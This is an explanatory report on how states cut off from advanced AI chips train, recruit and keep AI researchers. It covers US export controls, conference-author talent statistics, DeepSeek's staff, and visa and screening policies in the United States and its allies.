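# How states cut off from AI technology recruit and keep researchers

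## What technology exclusion is and why researchers matter to it

Technology exclusion means using law or policy to deny a state technology that others may have. Governments have long done this with weapons and the machines that make them. In artificial intelligence, they mainly restrict specialized chips, but they can also withhold finished AI models or the training that graduate students need to learn to build them. The United States imposes most of these restrictions, and China is its main target.

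A state cut off from AI technology can still train people, hire from abroad, call emigrants home and try to stop others from leaving. How much this helps depends on the state's goals and other resources, which a few terms help describe. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Latent AI capability means the people, chips, data and know-how that would let a state build frontier systems if it chose to, though it has not yet done so. A state can gain some of this capability without planning to, as a by-product of strong universities and a large software industry. Hedging means deliberately keeping the option to build a restricted technology quickly, without openly building it. Both ideas come from the study of nuclear weapons, where Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, distinguish latency from hedging by whether the state intends to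 create a weapons option.

### What goes into a frontier model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Data is the raw material, largely text and images from the internet. Algorithms are the methods and code that determine how a model learns. Compute is processing power, mostly from specialized chips, and a frontier model needs thousands of them working together. People are the fourth input. It is useful to count access to existing models as a fifth, because adapting someone else's model, or training a new one on its answers, costs much less than starting from nothing.

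Researchers and engineers work on all the other inputs to an AI model. They decide which data to use, how often to repeat it in training, and what size and shape the model should be. They write the software that spreads training over thousands of chips and keeps it going when some of them fail. Afterwards they correct the model's behavior with further training. They also occasionally find a better method, which can improve results as much as a great deal of extra hardware would. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose inventors had roughly the same amounts of data and compute as were available before.

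A good part of this work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that is hard to write down and that people learn by doing the work or by working beside someone who can. For example, in a training run on several thousand chips, the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training data, may fall for weeks and then suddenly jump. The cause might be a bad batch of data, a faulty chip or a setting that makes each adjustment to the model too large, or the jump might reverse on its own within an hour. The engineer on duty can wait, go back to a copy of the model saved before the jump and skip the data that came next, or restart with smaller adjustments. Every option uses compute, and a wrong guess can waste days of it. Developers have published all of these remedies, but knowing which remedy suits which jump is much harder to publish, and engineers mostly learn it by working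 on earlier runs.

Engineers in a state without large clusters of chips also get few chances to practice training large models. One way around this is to hire someone who has already worked on several large training runs.

### Who lacks what at the end of 2026

China faces the most elaborate controls. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and has since both tightened and loosened the limits. It still bans sales of the most advanced American AI chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), but in January 2026 it eased the rules for chips just below that level. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, had until then presumed that it would refuse such sales. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing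 Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200, a powerful processor for training and running AI models. Under the policy's strict conditions, shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the maker shipped to customers in the United States, an independent American laboratory had to check the goods, and the buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.

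Chinese companies did buy chips under this policy. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts Nvidia's licensed data center sales in China at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the shipments had stopped, but gave no reason. Beijing is responsible for part of the shortage because it has restricted H200 imports to reduce China's reliance on American technology. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips had presumably already passed US export controls.

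"Latent" doesn't describe China very well either, because its companies already build models not far behind the best. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report a British and American government test of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The test used a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to penetrate, about twenty hours' work for a human expert. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. The test covered only one skill, and the testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, but a country that can produce such a model is doing more than keeping an option open.

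Broad sanctions cut Russia and Iran off from much of Western finance and trade as well as from technology, including chips. When the Bureau eased its rules for China in January, it kept its presumption of denial for other states under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran. It also required applicants who wanted to sell to China to list any remote users of the chips in Russia, Iran and several other countries.

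The Gulf states can buy advanced chips, but exporters need a US license to send them there. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and their neighbors belong to groups of countries that US export law controls more closely. (*U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, 2025) lists Bahrain among them.) Licensing gives the US government bargaining power, because it can attach conditions about who uses the chips and how the buyer guards them.

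Most US allies can get the chips, but they lack a frontier developer of their own. Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China "producer states" and every other country, to varying degrees, a "dependent state". The two producers control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier systems, and the cost of staying at the leading edge multiplies by two to three and a half each year. For the allies, exclusion is mostly a possibility, though it became real for a time in June 2026, when a US order led the American developer Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide.

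### The November 2026 rule on data centers abroad

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could often rent time on chips they could not import. The Commerce Department concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network did not count as an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center in Malaysia could therefore sell a customer in Shanghai time on chips that no one could lawfully ship there. Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, sold computing time this way from Southeast Asian data centers. It is also under criminal investigation in the United States over suspected diversion of the chips themselves to China.

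On November 16, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security filed a rule that took effect three days later. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop remote computing in third countries from being used to get around the limits on physical shipments.

Under the new rule, whether an exporter needs a license depends on where the data center's customer has its headquarters. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the data center will provide "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US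 arms embargo. More than twenty countries are under such an embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

The rule sets the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip speed that US export rules use. Chips in the H200's class rate below 21,000 units each, so it takes somewhat more than 570 of them to exceed the limit. That is a small number by the industry's standards. AsiaOne reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the preceding months. The rule counts linked sites together, so an operator cannot get under the limit by spreading a customer across them. It also applies to data centers that take on such customers after the chips have arrived. Data centers that were already serving these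 companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license or risk losing access to future exports.

The rule also requires a license to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Commerce Department sees a raised risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Qualifying American-owned customers in those countries are exempt. The rule restores older license requirements for the country groups that include the Gulf states. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan for licensing advanced chips worldwide that the Trump administration had already declined to enforce. The repeal removes an export control category for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

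All this concerns hardware and who can use it. A Chinese company that loses access to a rented computing cluster in Malaysia still employs the engineers who ran jobs on it.

### What a government may want from its researchers

Governments that spend money on AI talent have different goals. Some want to catch up by building models as good as the leaders' before the leaders move on. For this a state needs people who have worked at or near the frontier, and a great many chips for them to use. Woodward and Rogoyski think that small and middle powers cannot train models at the leaders' pace.

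A state that only wants to keep an option open can take its time. It needs a standing group of people who keep their skills current, perhaps in universities or defense institutes, by training smaller models, and who could move to larger ones if chips became available. Outsiders will have trouble spotting this kind of hedging, because a professor who teaches machine learning does much the same work whether or not the defense ministry plans to use the students' skills.

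Reducing dependence is a less technically ambitious aim, and probably the realistic one for many US allies. It requires people who can run, adapt and secure models built by others, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend steady investment in talent for this purpose, along with guaranteed access to foreign models and computing capacity shared by neighboring countries. The European Commission has called for spending on talent on similar grounds, according to *Sovereign AI* (2025), which treats independence in AI as a matter of degree. An example from outside the US alliances is India's national AI program, which has a budget of about $1.14 billion and combines public investment in computing with open models for Indian languages.

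Whether a program succeeds depends on its aim. Training a thousand engineers to run downloaded models in a country's hospitals and ministries does nothing to help the country catch up, but it may make the country much more independent. Many programs serve more than one of these purposes, and their sponsors do not always say which.

### Two questions about people

Researchers are harder for one government to withhold from another than chips, but easier than data, algorithms or trained models. Sastry and colleagues explain that controls settled on chips because they are physical objects, a few companies dominate the key steps in making them, and a large cluster of them is hard to hide. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to withhold because they are easy to copy. A researcher, somewhat like a chip, can work in only one place at a time, but she can teach many colleagues what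 she knows and has her own preferences about where to live.

A host government can refuse a researcher a visa or limit what she sees after she arrives. Under the US rule on deemed exports, for example, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it. Her own government can impose exit controls, which require people to get official permission before traveling abroad. These restrictions affect where researchers end up working. Studies that track this generally treat the country of a researcher's first degree, rather than her nationality, as her country of origin. A returnee is someone who studied or worked abroad and then went back to her country of origin, and the retention rate is the share of researchers from a country who work there.

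Whether it matters if denial fails depends on how much skilled people can do without the best chips. If they can do little, a government that controls the chips can let them go where they like. If they can get much more out of worse chips, or help design better ones at home, then chip controls delay the excluded state, and the length of the delay depends on who is working there.

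## Where AI researchers are trained and where they work

People who study the movements of AI researchers count authors on scientific papers, because nobody keeps a register of the world's AI researchers. They usually use papers from NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, a yearly machine learning conference that accepts roughly a quarter of submissions. Accepted papers list each author's employer, and many authors post their degrees and earlier jobs online. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, counted authors this way for the 2018, 2019 and 2022 conferences. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has continued the counts.

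### The count at NeurIPS 2025

The Carnegie Endowment published the newest edition, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, in September 2026. The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Ma and Yang studied 10,280 of them, about 40 percent, whose careers they could follow from first degree to current employer. Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the career histories come from OpenReview, the website where authors submit their papers and describe their own careers. Ma and Yang processed the records with AI tools and had people check the results.

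This sample is much larger than MacroPolo's, but it isn't random. The study omits authors who leave their first degree off their OpenReview profiles. If authors in China fill in their profiles more often than authors elsewhere, the study overstates China's share.

In 2022, 46 percent of the authors worked in the United States and 27 percent in China. By 2025 the United States had 34 percent and China had 41 percent. 헤럴드경제's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), a Korean news report on the study, gives more exact figures, including these for the four places that trained the most authors:

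| | Share of authors with a first degree from there, 2022 | The same, 2025 | Retention rate, 2025 | Share of authors working there, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46.3% | 57.4% | 68.7% | 40.6% |
| United States | 19.8% | 13.3% | 88.7% | 34.2% |
| Europe | 7.2% | 6.4% | 60.1% | 6.9% |
| South Korea | 4.8% | 5.7% | 77.2% | 4.7% |

NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so the number of authors working in the United States probably grew even though their share shrank.

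The United States still gains far more researchers from other countries than it loses to them. In the 2025 sample, 2,300 authors had come to the United States after a first degree elsewhere, and 155 with an American first degree had left, a net gain of 2,145. China had 118 arrivals and 1,847 departures, a net loss of 1,729. Ma and Yang compare where each author took a first degree with where the author works now, so the figures combine moves from many years, and someone who left China in the 1990s counts the same as someone who left recently.

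About two thirds of the authors working in the United States therefore earned their first degrees abroad. The figures in 헤럴드경제 also imply that about 1,250 earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than the 1,214 who did so in the United States.

Europe, which the study counts separately from the United Kingdom, loses two fifths of the authors it trains but attracts enough others to end up with slightly more than it trained. ETH Zurich and Oxford both dropped out of the study's list of top institutions. MacroPolo's *Regional Dives*, which broke down the 2022 data, found that most of Europe's top researchers outside universities worked for American firms, for example at Google DeepMind in London or Google's laboratory in Zurich. A European government that wants to depend less on American AI can't count on those researchers as it can on its professors.

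South Korea keeps more of its graduates than any other place in the table except the United States. KAIST, its leading science and technology university, rose from fifteenth to third among the institutions, behind Peking University and Tsinghua University. Singapore employs 2.6 percent of the authors, a large share for a city-state, and both of its main universities have entered the top twenty. It probably achieved this mainly by hiring from abroad. MacroPolo had found that Singapore and Japan were the worst in the region at keeping their own graduates, although its samples were small.

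India's share by first degree fell from 6.2 percent to 4 percent, and no Indian institution made the list in either year. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* found that India had been keeping more of its researchers. Nearly all of them worked abroad in 2019, but a fifth stayed in India in 2022.

These counts provide little information about the states under the broadest sanctions. Iran and Israel supplied most of the Middle East's top researchers in the 2022 data, but the entire region had fewer than 35 people in the sample.

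### What the 30 to 1 ratio compares

According to the Carnegie study, 30 people with a Chinese first degree work in the United States for every person with an American first degree who works in China. In 2022 the ratio was 46 to 1. The press has misread the 30 to 1 ratio more often than any other figure in the study.

The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), reprinted from *The New York Times*, carried a summary saying that for every 30 Chinese researchers in the United States, only one in China "made the opposite journey". IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) went further and described that one as a researcher who moved from the United States to China. Readers could easily conclude from this that almost no Chinese researchers go home.

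China's retention rate does not show how many researchers left and came back. Yang Zhilin, for example, took a first degree at Tsinghua and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, then returned to China and founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. The study counts Yang as a Chinese-origin researcher working in China, just like a colleague who never left, so returnees raise the retention rate.

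The fall from 46 to 30 is also weaker evidence than it looks. The 2022 sample had about 460 Chinese graduates working in the United States, so a ratio of 46 to 1 implies only about ten American graduates working in China. With twelve, the ratio would have been 39 to 1, and with eight, 58 to 1. The 2025 figure is steadier because it is based on about forty people.

### Why China's share rose

A country can increase its share of the world's researchers by training more of them, keeping more of those it trains, or attracting more from elsewhere. The three fit together in a simple sum:

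share working in the country ≈ share trained there × retention rate + arrivals

Researchers who both trained and work in China made up 0.46 × 0.57 = 0.26 of all authors in 2022 and 0.57 × 0.69 = 0.39 in 2025. Ma and Yang report that everyone working in China made up 0.27 and 0.41 of authors in those years, so nearly all of them had trained there. In 2025, only 118 of the 4,174 authors in China, a little under 3 percent, had come from abroad, and some of those may be Chinese citizens who left for a first degree.

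Training and retention each explain about half of the rise. If China had trained more people but kept only 57 percent of them, as in 2022, its share from home-trained authors would have risen from 26 percent to about 32 percent. If it had kept 69 percent but trained no larger a share, the figure would also have been about 32 percent. Ma and Yang do not make this calculation, and it uses their rounded figures, so differences of about a point are not meaningful.

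Training has been growing for a long time. China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with about 500,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article by Ma in *The Washington Post*. Few of these graduates go into AI research, but China has over three times as many to choose from. Another government would need many years to copy this, because someone who publishes at NeurIPS in 2025 may have started university a decade earlier.

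China's retention of researchers has changed faster. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) reported that in the 2019 data, 34 percent of authors with a Chinese first degree were in China and about 56 percent were in the United States. In 2022, 57 percent were in China and 32 percent in the United States. In 2025, the shares were 69 percent and 21 percent.

Ma and Yang suggest two reasons: China's AI industry has more jobs to offer, and US visa rules have become stricter, especially for Chinese graduate students in science and engineering. Ma has also said that pay at companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot is now "pretty comparable" to pay in Silicon Valley, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). Both explanations are plausible, but the study records where people work, not why, and the two pressures grew over the same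 years, so the data can't separate their effects.

If visas are the main reason these people left, the United States could bring some of them back by changing its visa rules, but this would do less if they left mainly for jobs and pay.

MacroPolo calculated in 2020 that if every Chinese-origin researcher in the United States had to leave and returned to China, the United States would lose 29 percent of its top researchers and China would more than double its own. With the 2025 counts, the United States would lose about 36 percent of its authors, but China would gain only about 30 percent because it now has many more researchers at home.

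A separate count by *The Economist*, also of authors at NeurIPS 2025, supports most of this. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nearly 70 percent of those with Chinese first degrees had stayed in China, almost exactly the Carnegie figure. But according to 凤凰网, only 51 percent of the authors were Chinese graduates, against 57 percent in the Carnegie sample. Using 51 percent in the calculation above gives China about 36 percent of the authors. The American share would presumably be somewhat higher than 34 percent, which would make the two countries roughly level. There is therefore much better evidence that China has caught up than that it leads.

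### The researchers who stayed in the United States

Many more Chinese graduates now work in China, which could mean that Chinese researchers have been leaving the United States in large numbers. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) checked this by tracking individual people. It used MacroPolo's sample of 175 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS 2019, which had 675 authors. Of these, 100 had a first degree from China and were studying or working at an American institution at the time. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where each of the 100 was in 2025.

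Of the 100 researchers, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. The share who stayed had hardly changed despite years of visa delays, pandemic travel bans, and criminal cases against Chinese scientists that often collapsed. Historically, about 90 percent of the Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate stayed long term.

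The ten who left were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took leading positions at large technology firms and five became professors at top Chinese universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot, which has raised more than a billion dollars and whose models many American startups build on. A retention rate is a poor measure of what China gained, because it counts each of the ten as just one person out of a hundred.

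The 87 percent figure calls for caution. With only 100 people, chance alone could move it by six or seven points in either direction. It treats any institution with American headquarters as American, so someone who worked for Microsoft in Beijing would count as having stayed. Six years may also be too short a period, as some of the 87 may still go home. The *China AI Atlas*, an online project that tracks the careers of Chinese AI researchers, finds that many who went abroad long ago have returned, while many in the younger groups are still in postdoctoral posts or first jobs.

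Still, the result fits with China's rising retention rate. Chinese researchers already in the United States mostly stayed, while newer graduates were less likely to come. Sheehan and Zhuang saw signs of this in the 2022 data, and the Carnegie figures for 2025 strengthen the case. A host country can easily miss this kind of loss because it doesn't involve researchers leaving their jobs.

### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

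The Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025, partly because it had built its models with fewer advanced chips than its American rivals. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston 2025) uses OpenAlex, a public catalog of research, to trace where the 223 researchers who wrote the company's first five papers had worked and studied. Of the 201 with a known affiliation, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions, while only 49 had ever been at an American one.

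A year later, the Hoover Institution's *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, 2026) added two more papers to the analysis, bringing the total to 356 authors. The results barely changed. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145, or 53.5 percent, had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Eighty had an American affiliation at some point, and most of them were now in China. Among the authors who had moved between countries, 70 percent had ended up in China.

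The researchers at the center of DeepSeek have somewhat different backgrounds. Of the 31 authors who appear on all seven papers, only ten have purely Chinese careers on record. The 80 authors with American ties are also the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. A few heavily cited researchers may account for much of that average, since the corresponding group in the 2025 study had a mean of 2,168 citations but a median of only 565. DeepSeek staffed most of a frontier project with people who never left China, but this doesn't show that it could have done without the others.

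The records behind these figures contain obvious errors. The 2025 study lists Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka among the current American employers of DeepSeek's authors. People there are unlikely to have worked on a language model, and OpenAlex has probably merged the records of different people who share a name. Such errors assign some authors foreign employers they never had, so the true share of purely Chinese careers may be higher than 53.5 percent. Some of the authors are also not researchers. On one of the main papers, 30 of the 197 listed authors labeled data and 17 worked on business and compliance.

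Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States trains Chinese researchers and then fails to retain them. This can be consistent with Sheehan and Zhuang's findings because the two studies sampled different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in the United States and counted how many left, whereas Zegart and Johnston started with people who wrote papers for DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and counted how many had once been in the United States. The DeepSeek sample leaves out almost everyone who settled in the United States permanently, so it would show that "most returned" even if nearly every Chinese researcher in the United States stayed.

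The United States can retain most of its Chinese AI researchers even if a Chinese company's staff trained largely in China. Suppose that 1,000 Chinese graduates do AI research in the United States and 3,000 others have never left China. If 100 of the 1,000 go home, the United States has kept 90 percent of them. If a Chinese company then hires at random from the 3,100 people in China, about 97 percent of its staff will have trained entirely in China, and all of its employees with American experience will be returnees.

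About 30 percent of the people at DeepSeek with known affiliations have American ties, many more than this example would suggest. DeepSeek may have hired them on purpose, but the ties are often slight. Of the 49 researchers in the 2025 study who had been at American institutions, 31 were there for only one year. Some may have been visiting students whose hosts never expected them to stay. The real losses for the United States are people who leave after a long stay. Of the nine who spent five years or more there, only three still had an American affiliation, but nine people are too few to support a general claim about American retention.

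Restrictions on admitting Chinese students would affect the kind of person who, in the 2019 group, stayed in the United States about nine times out of ten, but would not affect the half or more of DeepSeek's authors who never studied or worked abroad.

### What the counts miss

All the NeurIPS studies count only people who publish. The companies with the strongest models publish only part of what they know, and their engineers often publish nothing. An engineer who spends a year keeping a training run going on thousands of chips has the tacit knowledge that an excluded state would most like to acquire, but may never write a conference paper.

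In 2022 Google was first on the list of top institutions, and Microsoft and Meta were also in the top ten, according to 헤럴드경제. In 2025 Google was seventh and the only company left in the top ten. The large American companies probably now publish a smaller share of their work, since it would be odd if they had become less important to AI research in those three years, though universities may simply have grown faster. Because most of the leading closed laboratories are American, the conference counts probably understate the American share of the people who know how to build frontier models.

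Only scattered evidence exists about who works inside those laboratories. *The Economist* found that 15 percent of the people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, according to 凤凰网. That is far below the roughly 36 percent of US-based NeurIPS authors whose first degree is from a Chinese university. But half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China, according to a leaked list. Laboratories differ so much that a conference average is a poor guide to any one of them.

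The counts also weight all authors equally, so a doctoral student who ran some of the experiments counts as much as the person who had the idea. The older MacroPolo studies tried to separate out a small elite. MacroPolo (2019) found that Chinese researchers did about 9 percent of the most elite work at the 2018 conference, much less than their share of the next tier. In 2022 the United States was still far ahead as the place where the top 2 percent worked, although China was gaining quickly in the wider group. China may have closed that gap since, but the overall shares for 2025 cannot show whether it has.

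Using the first degree as a stand-in for nationality causes other errors. Fei-Fei Li, a well-known computer vision researcher, grew up in Sichuan but took her first degree at Princeton, so these studies would count her as American. That is reasonable for many purposes, because the first degree shows where a researcher's early university training took place. It is a worse guide to who might return if their home country asked, or whom a government could stop from leaving, because those depend on citizenship and family, which the studies do not record.

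A researcher's place of work can be classified by the laboratory's location or by the employer's headquarters. Kaiming He and colleagues wrote the paper on ResNet, a network design that underlies much of modern AI, at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, so the research is Chinese by location and American by headquarters. MacroPolo used headquarters for some of its 2019 charts and location for others.

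The two Carnegie pieces give different figures for 2022. Sheehan and Zhuang give the United States 42 percent of the authors and China 28 percent, while Ma and Yang give 46 and 27. Neither piece explains the difference. Ma and Yang may have counted authors by where their institutions are headquartered, which would raise the American figure and lower the Chinese one. But they write of people working "in" each country, while Sheehan and Zhuang write of institutions, so this explanation doesn't fit very well. Ma and Yang may instead have recalculated the 2022 results, perhaps by leaving out authors with incomplete histories. Their figure for authors with a Chinese first degree that year, 46.3 percent, also differs slightly from the 47 percent that MacroPolo published.

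The choice of baseline hardly affects China's share, which rose by 13 or 14 points. The American share fell by 12 points on one baseline and by 8 on the other. The baseline also determines whether the share of Chinese graduates among top AI researchers in the United States rose or fell. Ma and Yang report that it rose by 4 points between 2022 and 2025, from about 32 percent to about 36. But KrASIA quotes the Paulson Institute's original figure for 2022 as 38 percent, which would mean the share fell slightly.

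## How the United States and its allies restrict foreign researchers

Ma and Yang gave stricter American visa rules as one of two likely reasons why more Chinese graduates now work in China. Researchers who are refused visas go on working elsewhere. The US government has also prosecuted scientists over undisclosed ties to China, forbidden Americans to help run advanced Chinese chip plants and, for about two weeks in June 2026, required a license before any foreign national could use two AI models. Britain and other allies screen foreign researchers before they arrive or get public money.

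### Visas for graduate students

In May 2020, President Trump signed Proclamation 10043, which bars some Chinese citizens from graduate-level study or research in the United States on F and J visas, the visas for students and exchange visitors. It applies to those with a link to any institution that supports "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of putting civilian technology to military use. Current funding from such an institution counts as a link, as does ever having studied or worked there. The proclamation exempts undergraduates, permanent residents, and people in fields that the government believes cannot help the Chinese military.

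The State Department has not published its list of institutions, but universities generally assume that it includes the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven engineering universities with close military ties. One of them, Harbin Institute of Technology, is a strong school for computing. A student who went there at eighteen can lose a place in an American doctoral program because she studied there, whatever she worked on.

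In *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*, Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk (2021) estimated that the proclamation would keep out 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start American graduate programs in science and engineering each year. Consular officers refused 1,964 applicants under the proclamation in fiscal year 2021. That count excludes students who knew about the rule and never applied.

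President Biden kept the proclamation, and the second Trump administration at first went much further. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students who had ties to the Communist Party or were studying in "critical fields", which he did not define. The State Department also stopped booking student visa interviews for about three weeks, then resumed them with a check of each applicant's social media. But in June Trump said Chinese students were welcome as part of a trade truce, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000 of them. That same month the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed limiting student stays to four years at a time, which is less than most American doctorates take.

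The United States restricts Iranians more broadly. A 2012 sanctions law denies visas to Iranians who want to study for careers in Iran's energy or nuclear industries, and since June 2025 a proclamation has suspended nearly all entry by Iranians, including students.

### The H-1B fee

A foreign graduate who wants to stay and work for an American company usually needs an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. The obstacle to getting one is the price, which is the same for every nationality.

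In September 2025, Trump issued a proclamation imposing a $100,000 charge on H-1B workers hired from outside the United States. A federal judge vacated the proclamation as an illegal tax (Accounting Today, *Trump H-1B charge tests bounds of fee-setting authority*, 2026), and an appeals court refused to revive it (Chowdhury, *Trump administration loses appeal over $100,000 H-1B visa fee*, July 2026). The administration renewed the blocked charge in September 2026 (Anderson, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, 2026).

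Meanwhile DHS had proposed a different fee through ordinary rulemaking. Employers would pay $103,265 for every petition that counts toward the yearly cap of 85,000 visas. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS issues proposed rule imposing $103k fee on cap-subject H-1B petitions* (2026) puts the expected revenue at $8.8 billion a year. That is almost exactly 85,000 times the fee, so DHS must be assuming that employers will still use every visa despite the fee.

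The new fee, still a proposal in late September, would reach many people whom the old one missed. It would apply even when the worker is already in the country and only changing status, according to *$103,265 Fee Planned for All Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions* (Cardman, 2026). A company that hired an Indian or Chinese student from a nearby university, such as Stanford, after a doctorate would pay an extra $103,265. Universities would not pay because they are exempt from the cap, according to *DHS Proposed Rule* (2026), Brown University's guidance for its staff.

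A large AI developer that pays a researcher several hundred thousand dollars a year could absorb the fee, but a startup might not be able to. *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (Oschinski et al., 2025) reports that immigrants founded two thirds of the top American AI startups. DHS describes the fee as a way to pay for the immigration system, and most H-1B workers are Indian, so it makes little sense as a way to deny technology to China. It could still push some Chinese researchers to go home.

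### Prosecutions under the China Initiative

The Justice Department ran the China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022 with the stated aim of countering economic espionage. In many of the cases against academics, however, prosecutors charged researchers with fraud or false statements for allegedly hiding a Chinese post or grant when applying for federal money. Researchers could face prison on these charges without being accused of passing secrets to China.

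In *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess*, Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021) report on a database they built for *MIT Technology Review* of 77 cases under the US Justice Department's China Initiative. The cases had 148 defendants, nearly 90 percent of them of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted or had pleaded guilty. In the best-known failure, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later.

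Researchers also faced pressure outside the courts. In 2019 the South China Morning Post reported that universities had removed Chinese-American professors for allegedly failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions, and that some Chinese scholars had lost ten-year visas without explanation. The Justice Department stopped using the name "China Initiative" for its program in 2022 after concluding that it had fed a perception of bias.

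The government still prosecutes theft. Early in 2026 a jury convicted a Chinese national of stealing Google's proprietary information about AI development while working there. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) cites the case in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*. Such a case concerns what one person took, and it does not make every colleague with a Chinese co-author worry about old grant forms.

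### Americans at Chinese chip plants

Most of these rules restrict foreigners in the United States, but one from October 2022 restricts Americans in China. It requires a license before any "US person" may support the making of advanced chips at a Chinese plant. A US person can be a citizen, a permanent resident or anyone physically in the United States, and "support" includes servicing a machine or arranging a delivery. The rule covers plants that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, or memory chips past similar thresholds.

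The rule had an immediate effect because Chinese chipmakers relied on such people. *The Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies that month. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it worked out which plants the rule covered. A year later the Commerce Department exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in close allies, so the rule now mainly affects those who work for Chinese firms.

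Some of those people could choose between keeping their jobs and keeping their American citizenship. Gerald Yin, the founder of the chip equipment maker AMEC, had spent two decades in Silicon Valley and was an American citizen in 2022. AMEC's annual report for 2024 listed Yin as a Chinese national.

The rule covers chips, and no rule as broad covers AI models. An American may train language models for a company in Hangzhou without a license, unless they know the work will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

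### Screening in Britain, Canada and Australia

Britain's Foreign Office has screened foreign students since 2007 through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which covers postgraduate study and research in sensitive subjects, including computer science and AI. Citizens of the European Union, the United States, Japan and a few other countries are exempt. Everyone else must obtain a certificate before applying for a visa. Applicants for the certificate must describe their proposed research, earlier work and source of funding.

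The scheme began as a safeguard against weapons of mass destruction. In 2020 the government added advanced conventional weapons, and in 2021 it extended the requirement from students to employed and visiting researchers. Refusals rose from 13 in 2016 to 128 in 2020 and 1,104 in 2022, according to figures that *The Guardian* obtained. The wider scope must account for much of that rise, so it is hard to say whether officials also became stricter with similar applicants.

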